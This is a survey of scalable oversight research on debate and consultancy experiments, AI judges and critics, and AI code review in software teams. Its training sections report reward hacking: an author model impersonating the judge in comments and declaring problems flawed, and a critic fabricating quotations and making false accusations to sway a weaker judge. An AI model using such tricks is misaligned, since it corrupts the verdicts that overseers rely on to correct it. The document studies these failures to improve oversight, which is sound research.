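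When a panel of three AI judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority usually changed their answer to match the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Among panels of seven, discussion improved accuracy only in those that combined different models and simulated personalities, where it rose from 58% to 64%. The experiment did not separate the effects of these two factors.

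Rahman and colleagues had better results. When they prompted AI judges to imitate the backgrounds and beliefs of individual participants, the judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without these profiles. Both studies used claims about well-documented facts that the judging models could have been trained on, so neither shows how AI judges would do on questions they could not already answer.

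### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

All of these comparisons use a consultant that is wrong about half the time. Recchia and colleagues, however, argue that new methods should have to beat open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers.

Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much this matters. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Assume that judges respond to it as they did to GPT-4o in the experiment, accepting a sound answer 84% of the time and rejecting a wrong one 37% of the time in consultancy, and being right 70% of the time in debate whichever side is true:

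| | Wrong answers caught, of 10 | Sound answers rejected, of 90 | Correct judgements, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Consultancy | 3.7 | 14.5 | 79 |
| Debate | 7.0 | 26.9 | 70 |

Debate catches almost twice as many wrong answers as consultancy but also rejects almost twice as many sound ones. On these assumptions, debate gives more correct judgements than consultancy only if the model is right less than about 70% of the time. This calculation is crude, because judges who knew that the model was usually right would probably trust it more, and so accept more sound answers but also more wrong ones. Debate might also work less well on a model's own mistakes than on assigned falsehoods, because the honest debater would have to argue for an answer that the model considers wrong.

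Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a rater deals with a single model that may have learned to mislead. They make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time to deliberately create the dishonesty that training might produce unintentionally. This also gives the judge the same 50/50 starting point as in debate, where exactly one side is right. They acknowledge that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues add that the even split helps statistically, because it gives the experiment equal numbers of right and wrong cases to study. If the consultant were right 90% of the time, only a tenth of the sessions would show how judges handle errors.

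Recchia and colleagues chose open consultancy to study what happens when a rater has seen the model's real answer and expects it to be right. The term comes from Roger (2024), who argued that an untrained consultant is too weak a baseline and proposed training it to win the judge's approval, which would make it even harder to beat.

According to Recchia and colleagues, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) criticises assigned consultancy as a benchmark and proposes a metric for how well a protocol encourages a model to tell the truth instead of deceiving. Developers who train on judges' verdicts need a protocol that does this well.

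A simple measure of how strongly a setup rewards honesty is how much more often a model wins when it defends the truth than when it defends a falsehood. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, a truthful consultant persuaded the judge 84% of the time and an untruthful one 63%, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the truthful side won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, a difference of 40 points. By this measure, debate rewarded honesty about twice as strongly as consultancy.

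When a consultant argues for the right answer exactly half the time, the gap between how often honest and dishonest consultants persuade the judge equals twice the judge's accuracy minus 100%. Accuracy with assigned sides therefore measures the reward for honesty. This is a good argument for the design, though it is little evidence of whether the resulting labels would be better than the model's own answers. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the gap was 68 points for human debate and 48 for human consultancy. With GPT-4, it was 56 for debate and 60 for consultancy.

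An average like this can still include questions on which lying works. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who started with the false general view were right 44.4% of the time after a debate, so the false side won more often than the true one among them. The consultants and debaters in these experiments were assigned false claims at random, whereas a model in training could learn to favour false claims that fit what judges already believe.

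### Why a hidden text favours debate

Among results with a direct comparison, debate's best with human judges is its ten-point advantage over consultancy in 2023. That advantage depended on judges being unable to open the story. Hiding the story helps debate because judges start at 50% accuracy, so anything true they learn is a gain. By contrast, Parrish and colleagues' judges were right almost 70% of the time after 90 seconds with the story and no other help. Hiding the story also helps because debaters know more than the judge only from having read the text, so once they quote a sentence, the judge understands it as well as they do.

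The interface also guarantees that quotations are genuine, so a dishonest debater can leave out a passage or misread it but cannot invent one. An opponent with the same text can usually expose an omission with a single quotation, which makes refuting a lie easier than telling one under these conditions. When the difficulty lies in the reasoning, a quotation may not be enough, because both debaters can cite the same facts and disagree about what follows from them. Michael and colleagues list this among the limits of their experiment. With AI judges, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found no consistent advantage for debate over direct answering when no information was hidden from the judge.

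The closest real rating tasks involve long records that the rater has no time to read, such as the lease. One model could defend the summary while another quotes clause 31, and the first could reply with clause 38 if that clause exempts the tenant. A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the lease. Rating an AI agent that has worked for hours may be an even better match, since nobody will read the whole log of its commands and results, but both debaters can search it. The agent must not be able to alter the log.

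However, a rater can usually open the lease, which makes the task more like Parrish and colleagues' experiments, in which quotations helped and arguments added nothing. Showing the rater only clauses 31 and 38 might work as well as a debate. The experiments so far do not settle this, because Michael and colleagues did not test judges who saw only the quotations. That comparison would take little extra work, since the researchers already have the quotations from each debate.

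Medical advice, mathematical proofs and questions of legal interpretation are a worse match, because the rater may have every relevant document and still lack the training to choose between two readings of them. The COVID-19 claims fall somewhere in between. Debaters could cite published research, but judges had to decide what it implied, and debate raised accuracy by only seven points.

The experiments also gave the judge two answers, one of them correct. Raters who produce training data often compare two flawed answers, such as one lease summary with the wrong notice period and another that omits a penalty for leaving early. In a debate between those two, neither side would be defending an accurate summary, and these experiments do not show what a judge would conclude.

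## AI judges and training against an assisted judge

A model trained on judges' verdicts may learn which errors they miss. Few experiments with people have tested this, because training takes so many verdicts. At three minutes each, 100,000 verdicts would take 5,000 hours. Researchers therefore often use a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the model it judges, to stand in for a person supervising a more capable AI. They can then train a model on an assisted judge's verdicts and see whether its flaws shift to kinds the assistant does not check for, like the omissions in the earlier hypothetical example.

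Judge hacking means learning to win a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors. In the main training experiment so far, an AI critic reduced judge hacking by the author model. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, and it won almost every debate until the researchers limited the length of its critiques.

### Weak judges and strong debaters

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of 128 two-answer questions, without training any model. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. Three of the sets depended on a text that only the debaters could read, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment with people. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and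 science, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine sets but did less well against a judge answering alone. On sets where the text was hidden from the judge, debate did better than a judge without the text, but not better than a judge who could read it. On the other sets, debate had little or no advantage over a judge answering alone, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than in earlier studies, and extra rounds made little difference.

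Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend, to find out what training on the verdicts would reinforce. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant's choice was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts would reward the consultant's mistakes as much as its correct answers. In open debate, where a second model opposed the chosen answer, the judge accepted right choices slightly less often than in open consultancy and rejected wrong ones much more often. The calculation based on Rahman and colleagues' figures showed the same trade-off.

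Debate may become less reliable as the gap between supervisor and AI widens. *Scaling laws for scalable oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), as summarised by Elasky and colleagues, compared four forms of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in strength, but all four success rates fell as the supervised system became stronger.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

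Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. The author model wrote its own solution, and a second copy of the same model agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with open consultancy, which has no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with grids.

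They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. A judge who accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the solution itself, according to a review of its written reasoning:

| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
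|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two differences are not statistically significant. In those pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked less when a critic was present. The judge summarised the critic's opinion and treated it as evidence, much as the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study relied on GPT-4's review.

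In the three successful pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own score. The judge improved by adopting the critic's judgments, much as CriticGPT's contractors did. Such a judge probably adopts the critic's mistakes too, and the critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Leaving out the rebuttals changed the verdict in at most 6% of cases. With debate, the share of wrong solutions accepted by the successful judges fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and these judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting wrong answers does more harm in training, since it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct answer only withholds a reward. Their argument is only partly true when training compares answers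 with one another, because the model then becomes less likely to give a correct answer that loses the comparison.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and because the two conditions always held or failed together, the experiment cannot show which one matters. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, the first pairing gained 7.3 points instead of 14.

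### Training models to win debates

In the experiments above, the model being judged does not change. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the debaters on questions about stories from QuALITY. They report the first gain in judge accuracy from such training. An earlier attempt by Radhakrishnan (2023) produced no significant increase.

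The debaters in that experiment had to defend an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so they could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers. The result therefore supports the hope that practice helps the honest side more than the dishonest one, but it does not show how training against an assisted judge affects a model's own mistakes.

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained an author model, which wrote its own solutions to mathematics problems, together with a critic, and used a weaker model as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe the outcome as mixed. The solutions became more accurate, but judge hacking grew worse over training, mainly because the critic learned to win by persuading the judge of faults that did not exist.

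An author can still improve in training when its critic misleads the judge. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and that spurious critiques lower these figures to 50% and 10%. The judge still accepts correct solutions more often, by 40 percentage points instead of 50, so training continues to favour them. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would reject half of the correct solutions. A critic can therefore be good enough for training an author but still mislead a person deciding whether to use a particular answer.

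Other attempts have also had uneven results. Gould and colleagues (2026) simulated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the most successful. According to Kenton and colleagues, adding a critic made the selected solutions more accurate, but also optimising the critic added little. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train language models in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' prover–estimator game. They report misaligned incentives despite carefully matching the rewards to the theory.

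### Training against a judge with a critic

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran the clearest test of whether a critic protects a judge when another model is trained against that judge. The author, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. The judge solved about 67% of the problems when it attempted them itself. The author started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

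The researchers trained the author in three ways. In the first, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the second, a critic read each solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the author. The same network served as both author and critic and learned from both roles. The third method replaced the judge with an answer key, to show how well the author could do with a perfect reward. The researchers used the correct answers to measure all three methods, but used them for training only in the third.

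They counted judge hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. This coefficient measures how closely the verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a judge who is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects, then

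MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In an invented example, an author gets 70 of 100 problems right both before and after it learns to hack the judge:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 63 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 9 | 27 |
| Average reward | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 73% |
| MCC | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The reward has risen by a third, although the answers are no better. The judge's accuracy still looks good because most answers are right, but the MCC has fallen by more than half.

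In the real experiment, the judge without a critic showed this pattern, as the reward rose while the MCC fell steadily, and the author's accuracy on new problems peaked and then declined. The author had learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also wrote in authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. Over the same period, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

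With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with peaks of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with the answer key. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the plain judge and the answer key, though that gap was less than five points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

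The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse after the peak. Comparing peaks favors the plain judge, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. However, some of the stability may come from slower learning, which would delay judge hacking. To keep the two roles in balance, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value and used only half of each training batch to teach the author to solve problems. Slower learning would not easily explain the higher peak, but a training run with a plain judge at the same reduced speed would show how much of the later stability came from the critic.

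### How the critic learned to win

In early trials, the critic's critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques. The researchers then set a limit of 50 to 150 words, depending on the run, and penalised critiques that exceeded it. They think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training without such restrictions. However, a critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

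Instructions did not keep the critic honest. Its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end. A different prompt, which told it to present the strongest case against the author, led to the same behaviour. Because the critic received more reward when the author lost, it learned to point out steps the author had really skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problems.

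The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then fabricated quotations, falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis, and the judge often believed it. When rebuttals were allowed, the weakened judge trained the author to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge did with a critique alone. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not improve the verdicts of a judge assessing a fixed model, so rebuttals may help mainly when the debaters are learning to exploit the judge.

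In preliminary runs, using a fixed model as the critic gave results similar to those with the plain judge, or worse. The researchers concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the author. This matters for human raters because developers usually give them a finished critic and then train the author for a long time. Gould and colleagues' finding that optimising the critic added little suggests otherwise, but they selected among samples. Selection can reveal only tricks that the original model already uses occasionally, while training can teach new ones.

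In a separate test, the researchers rewarded the critic for being right about the author's answer, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic had information it could not convey to the judge. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap in summarization. Kenton and colleagues suspect the critic improved slowly because the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

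### Whether the flaws moved

If the author had found a kind of wrong answer that both the judge and the critic accepted, the judge's verdicts would have matched the truth less closely and the MCC would have fallen. The MCC stayed stable under the standard judge, which is evidence against a large shift toward such answers. After debate training, the author no longer impersonated the judge, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

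The evidence covers only final answers. A right answer that rested on bad reasoning counted as correct, so the author could have learned to write worse explanations without lowering any score. The researchers also say that they do not fully understand which kinds of hacking the critic prevented. To test whether the author's flaws had shifted toward kinds the assisted judge misses, researchers could sort its wrong answers by kind, before and after training, and measure how often the judge caught each kind. That would be harder for legal summaries or research plans, where a wrong detail can be difficult to spot in an otherwise sound document.

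Adding a critic moved part of the problem from the author to the critic. The author's tricks no longer corrupted the verdicts as they had with a plain judge, but the critic could trick the judge, especially the weaker one, into rejecting sound work. This is better for training because the author's accuracy held up, but the critic needs supervision too.

Two other results are relevant to ordinary RLHF. In one preliminary run, the judge chose between two solutions, as human raters usually do. The author hacked this judge faster than a judge that saw a single solution, because the judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The researchers did not test pairs with a critic. Hacking also developed faster in another run, which trained on only a fifth of the problems. The researchers suggest that a trick that fools the judge on one problem tends to work on others, whereas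 mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. Tricks learned on a few easily misjudged tasks could therefore spread to tasks that the judge would otherwise assess well.

### Errors that models share

A critic cannot correct a mistake that it would make itself. Suppose an author and an equally capable critic each get 20 out of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the critic knows the right answer to about 16 of the 20 questions that the author gets wrong, but if they both miss the same 14 questions, it knows only six. The critic's accuracy is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing which questions the author and the critic each get wrong.

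*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures this overlap, adjusting for the agreement expected when two models are both usually right. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. If the trend continues, a better critic will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be ones that the model it critiques also makes.

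A model may catch an error when checking a solution even if it would make the same error when solving the task. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the author and the critic were copies of the same model. The models solved 60–74% of the tasks, but they were right 76–91% of the time when judging whether a solution was correct. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of the puzzles, so about 40 of every 100 solutions were wrong. Even if its accuracy as a checker was only 76% and all its errors were wrong solutions that it accepted, it must have recognised about 16 of the 40. A critic from the same family can evidently find many of the author's mistakes, but it also accepted wrong solutions much more often than it objected to right ones.

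A fair test of whether a critic from another model family finds more flaws has to compare critics of equal ability. The code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues happens to come close. Claude Opus 4.7 repaired slightly more of GPT-5.5's faulty programs than GPT-5.5 did, but this could be because it was the stronger programmer. The two models repaired equally few of Claude Opus 4.7's faulty programs. The numbers are too small to show that model family matters, and the experiment measured repairs, not whether the reviewer noticed a flaw.

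The evidence on mixing model families is also modest, as the jury results in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* showed. Using a critic from another developer is a sensible precaution, but developers should still measure which of the author model's natural mistakes it misses. In Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the critic helped even though it shared all its weights with the author model and the judge was another Gemini model. A shared origin therefore does not make a critic useless, though the training could not have penalised a false belief that all three models held.

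### How far the results apply to people

Some of the tricks the models learned would probably not fool a person. For example, a human rater would notice a solution that contained remarks in the rater's own voice. Other tricks are more worrying. Parrish and colleagues found that longer arguments persuaded people more, and a confident claim with a made-up quotation would probably mislead a rater who had no time to look it up. Automatic checks would catch made-up quotations, but not exaggerated complaints about missing steps.

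Human raters also have weaknesses that AI judges may not share. They tire, look for confirmation of what they already think, and may spend less effort as they come to trust an assistant. But AI judges may benefit less from debate than people do, as most of Carro and colleagues' tests suggested. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also suspected that models are better prepared to answer questions directly than to judge debates. Weak results with AI judges are therefore not strong evidence that people would gain nothing.

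An unchanging AI judge tends to make the same mistakes on thousands of problems, so the model being trained can exploit a single trick throughout. Human raters vary, and they can warn each other about a new trick. But the reward model trained on their verdicts also stays the same until someone retrains it, so in that respect the AI judge is a better stand-in for the whole RLHF system than for a single rater.

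In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the critic read every new solution while the author was learning. When a critic only helps people rate a sample of answers, the reward model has to learn from those ratings which flaws the critic would have found, then score new answers without its help. The protection they measured may be lost at that step. Their result is more relevant to a system in which a critic keeps reading the author's work throughout training and an AI judge, checked by people, gives the rewards.

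Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between a human and a superhuman AI may cause different failures from the gap between two similar models. They add that developers may use one generation of models to judge the next, which the experiment resembles more closely. But the experiment used mathematics problems with definite answers, and they expect misleading arguments to be harder to detect when a question has no definite answer.

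Researchers could test people on the results of such training without paying them to supply the rewards. They would save copies of the author and the critic from several points in training and ask people to judge the author's answers, some with the critic's help and some without. Wen and colleagues used a simpler version of this design when they compared outputs from before and after RLHF. Adding the critic would show whether people catch each kind of flaw less often as the author learns, and whether a critic trained to persuade an AI judge also misleads people.

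## AI code review in everyday software work

Many software teams already use AI to review code every day. When a developer proposes a change to a program, called a pull request, an AI reviewer comments on particular lines, often within minutes. The developer fixes the problem, replies that there isn't one, or ignores the comment, and a colleague usually decides whether to accept the change. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer alone was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, so researchers can observe AI-assisted review on a scale that no experiment could match.

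Developers act on about half to three quarters of the comments from the better-received tools. There is little reliable evidence on whether fewer bugs reach users. In the company studied most closely, people reviewed a smaller share of changes as AI review spread.

### OpenAI's deployed reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI reviewer that checks every pull request inside OpenAI. CriticGPT saw only a question and a short answer, but this reviewer can search the whole project and run code. A GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms with those abilities than without them.

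The team wanted each comment to be worth the developer's time. They express a comment's value as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a missed bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment is then worth showing if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If the missed bug would waste only four minutes, even a comment that is certain to be right is not worth showing, because checking it takes longer than that.

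Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. As a result, when the tool leaves no comment, a developer cannot tell whether the model found nothing or found a possible problem but rated it too uncertain to show. The team makes the opposite choice for the automated checks that OpenAI uses to train its coding models, tolerating false alarms to catch more errors. The tool's record with developers is therefore weak evidence about how well those checks work in training.

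Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, and over 80% of the reactions left on comments were positive. The reviewer's underlying model also writes much of the code, so it could miss the kinds of mistake it tends to make. Authors acted on 46% of comments on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% of comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but these figures cover only the problems it reported.

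In a separate test, the reviewer found a larger share of known bugs in human-written code than in Codex's code. The gap matters because a reviewer that is weaker on its own model's code would help least where developers increasingly need it. The test was also lenient in that it included only bugs that an earlier reviewer model had found and people had confirmed, which excluded any bug that every generation of the reviewer misses.

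### How often developers act on comments

Independent studies give very different acceptance rates, partly because they count different things. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers on open-source Python projects. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) examines a tool at the manufacturer Beko. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examines 16 tools that run automatically on the code-sharing site GitHub.

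| Setting | What counts as acceptance | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Copilot, Cursor and Codex, 341 projects | Someone marks the comment as resolved or replies that they fixed the problem | 71% |
| Beko | The comment carries the label "resolved" | 73.8% |
| 16 tools, 178 projects | A code change addresses the comment | 0.9–19.2% |

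In the last setting, 60% of human reviewers' comments led to changes. Sun and colleagues found that developers acted more often on comments that were short or included code, and on reviews they had requested. Cynthia and colleagues likewise found that a ready-made code suggestion was the strongest predictor of acceptance. Suggestions that take one click to apply are easier to accept whether or not they are right.

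The number of wrong comments is harder to establish. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that developers had left unresolved. The most common explanations were that the suggestion was incorrect or that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply, so it is unclear why developers left the other 93% unresolved, and some may just have been busy.

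An accepted comment may also be wrong, and a comment may be marked resolved when the problem hasn't been fixed. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The developer reformats the line, which makes the comment outdated without fixing anything. After a later edit, the function rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The next edit fixes the problem completely, but the one after that brings it back by changing a different part of the program.

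To see how misleading such signals can be, Alenezi built artificial histories of small Python programs containing 441 review concerns. A rule that treated a concern as resolved once its line had changed was wrong for 72.9% of the concerns that were still unresolved. Alenezi designed the histories to include partial repairs and problems that came back, so the figure does not estimate how often the rule would fail in real projects.

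Even a perfect count of correct, accepted comments would not include the bugs that nobody mentioned. Suppose a set of changes contains 50 bugs. One reviewer posts 20 comments, 16 of which lead to repairs, and another posts 80 comments, 40 of which lead to repairs. The first reviewer has the higher acceptance rate, 80% against 50%, but leaves 34 bugs in the code, while the second leaves 10.

### Whether fewer defects reach users

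Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer of OpenAI's merged changes now need a later bug fix, the outcome that matters most. They give no figure or comparison group, and OpenAI's coding models were improving over the same period. At Beko, most developers noticed only a minor improvement in code quality. According to Yang and colleagues, the Beko study also found that pull requests took longer to close on average and that developers complained of faulty and irrelevant comments.

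*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, a system that filters out code changes not eligible for automatic handling and scores the risk of the rest. It then puts these through an AI review and automatic checks, and adds those that pass to the product. The paper reports that RADAR had added more than 331,000 changes. These were later reversed by developers a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often.

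However, RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so they would have caused fewer incidents under any form of review. To measure what the AI review adds, Meta would have to send a random sample of the eligible changes to human reviewers instead. The figures suggest that a company can identify changes that need little human attention, much as Google DeepMind's fact-checking system identified sentences that its AI could judge alone.

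### One company's push to double its output

The most detailed independent evidence comes from a mid-sized software firm that had AI review in place while trying to increase output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer. By the end of the study period, AI tools were used in about 90% of changes, and the average active developer produced 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2.

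The number of changes grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of changes that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21% of changes. Combining these figures shows roughly what happened for every 100 changes the company used to handle:

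| Human review | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewer approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All changes | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The ninefold figure is approximate because the percentages and the growth in volume may not start from the same months.

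He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers merged fell only slightly. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, also fell slightly as a share of all changes. Developers who submitted AI-written changes opened more bug fixes in the following week, but they also opened more new features, and the difference between the two was negligible.

These measures could still hide a growing problem. Reverts per developer rose about 1.4-fold while changes rose 1.8-fold, so a smaller share of changes was reverted, but users are affected by the total number of faults. A revert also happens only after someone notices a fault, and people were now looking at a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

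The study also cannot show what the AI reviewer contributed. The researchers estimated how AI coding tools affected output, but for review they reported only trends and did not compare similar changes with and without AI comments. Some of the fall in human review was due to company policy, since the firm began automatically approving some changes late in the period.

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) comes closer to isolating the AI reviewer's effect. It treats GitHub's launch of Copilot Reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment on open-source projects. After a project adopted the tool, its maintainers could review people's contributions faster, but they also received many more at first, which increased their total work. Over time people contributed less, while automated accounts kept submitting more, and those submissions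 took longer to review. Faster feedback seems to have attracted more code to check, so an AI reviewer may not save the human attention it is supposed to.

### Whether reviewers search less

The controlled experiment by Tufano and colleagues is still the best evidence that AI comments narrow a reviewer's own search. Developers who started from GPT-4's review concentrated on the lines it had picked out. They were as confident in their reviews as developers working alone, so their confidence was no sign that they had searched less widely. None of the field studies here recorded where reviewers looked with and without AI comments.

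Reviewers at He and colleagues' company may be writing fewer comments because they are searching less, but a doubled workload would also explain the drop. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people also now write fewer comments per thousand lines of code in the open-source projects of 224 organisations. If AI tools write longer code for the same task, that rate would fall even if reviewers were just as careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that researchers studying how AI affects review effort have reached opposite conclusions from the same dataset, depending on which projects and coding agents they included.

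Some of the loss may be social. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites research by Alami and colleagues finding that AI review weakens a team's shared sense of responsibility for its code, partly because an AI reviewer does not return favours as a colleague would.

Tufano and colleagues' remedy was to show people the AI's review only after they had written their own, but developers may not want that. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at the Swedish company WirelessCar, one that presented an AI review at the start and one that developers could question when they wished. Developers generally preferred to start from the AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

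If people do search less, they are most likely to miss the flaws that AI reviewers rarely notice. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined changes to instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI had reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. Formatting accounted for 19.0% of the AI's comments and 2.8% of people's, while missing content accounted for 5.4% of the AI's comments and 24.6% of people's. The researchers then ran three AI reviewers on such changes, and these reproduced at most 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised and experts had confirmed.

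The scoring gave no credit for valid points that only the AI made. Instruction files are also unusually hard to review, because no test can show that a rule is unnecessary. The best agent in Yang and colleagues' study caught most of the ordinary bugs that human reviewers had caught. A team that relies on an AI reviewer may therefore do well on bugs but become worse at noticing that something is missing or should not be there.

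### Counting the bugs that got through

A company could count some of its missed bugs with the method Yang and colleagues used to build their test. They started from bug fixes and traced each one back to the change that last touched the repaired lines. Because that change might only have reformatted the code, they had an AI model discard doubtful links. When they checked 40 of the resulting cases by hand, 37 described a real defect that a reviewer could have detected. After tracing its own bugs this way, the company could look up whether a person, an AI or neither had commented on the faulty change.

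That would show which kinds of bug get past both reviewers, but not whether the AI's comments made people less careful, because teams may give riskier changes more human review. To find out, the company could hide the AI's comments from a random half of its reviewers until they had finished, then compare the bugs later found in each group's changes. This is feasible for a firm that handles thousands of changes a month, but the results would lag behind the tools because bugs that a new AI reviewer tends to miss are noticed only after they cause trouble.
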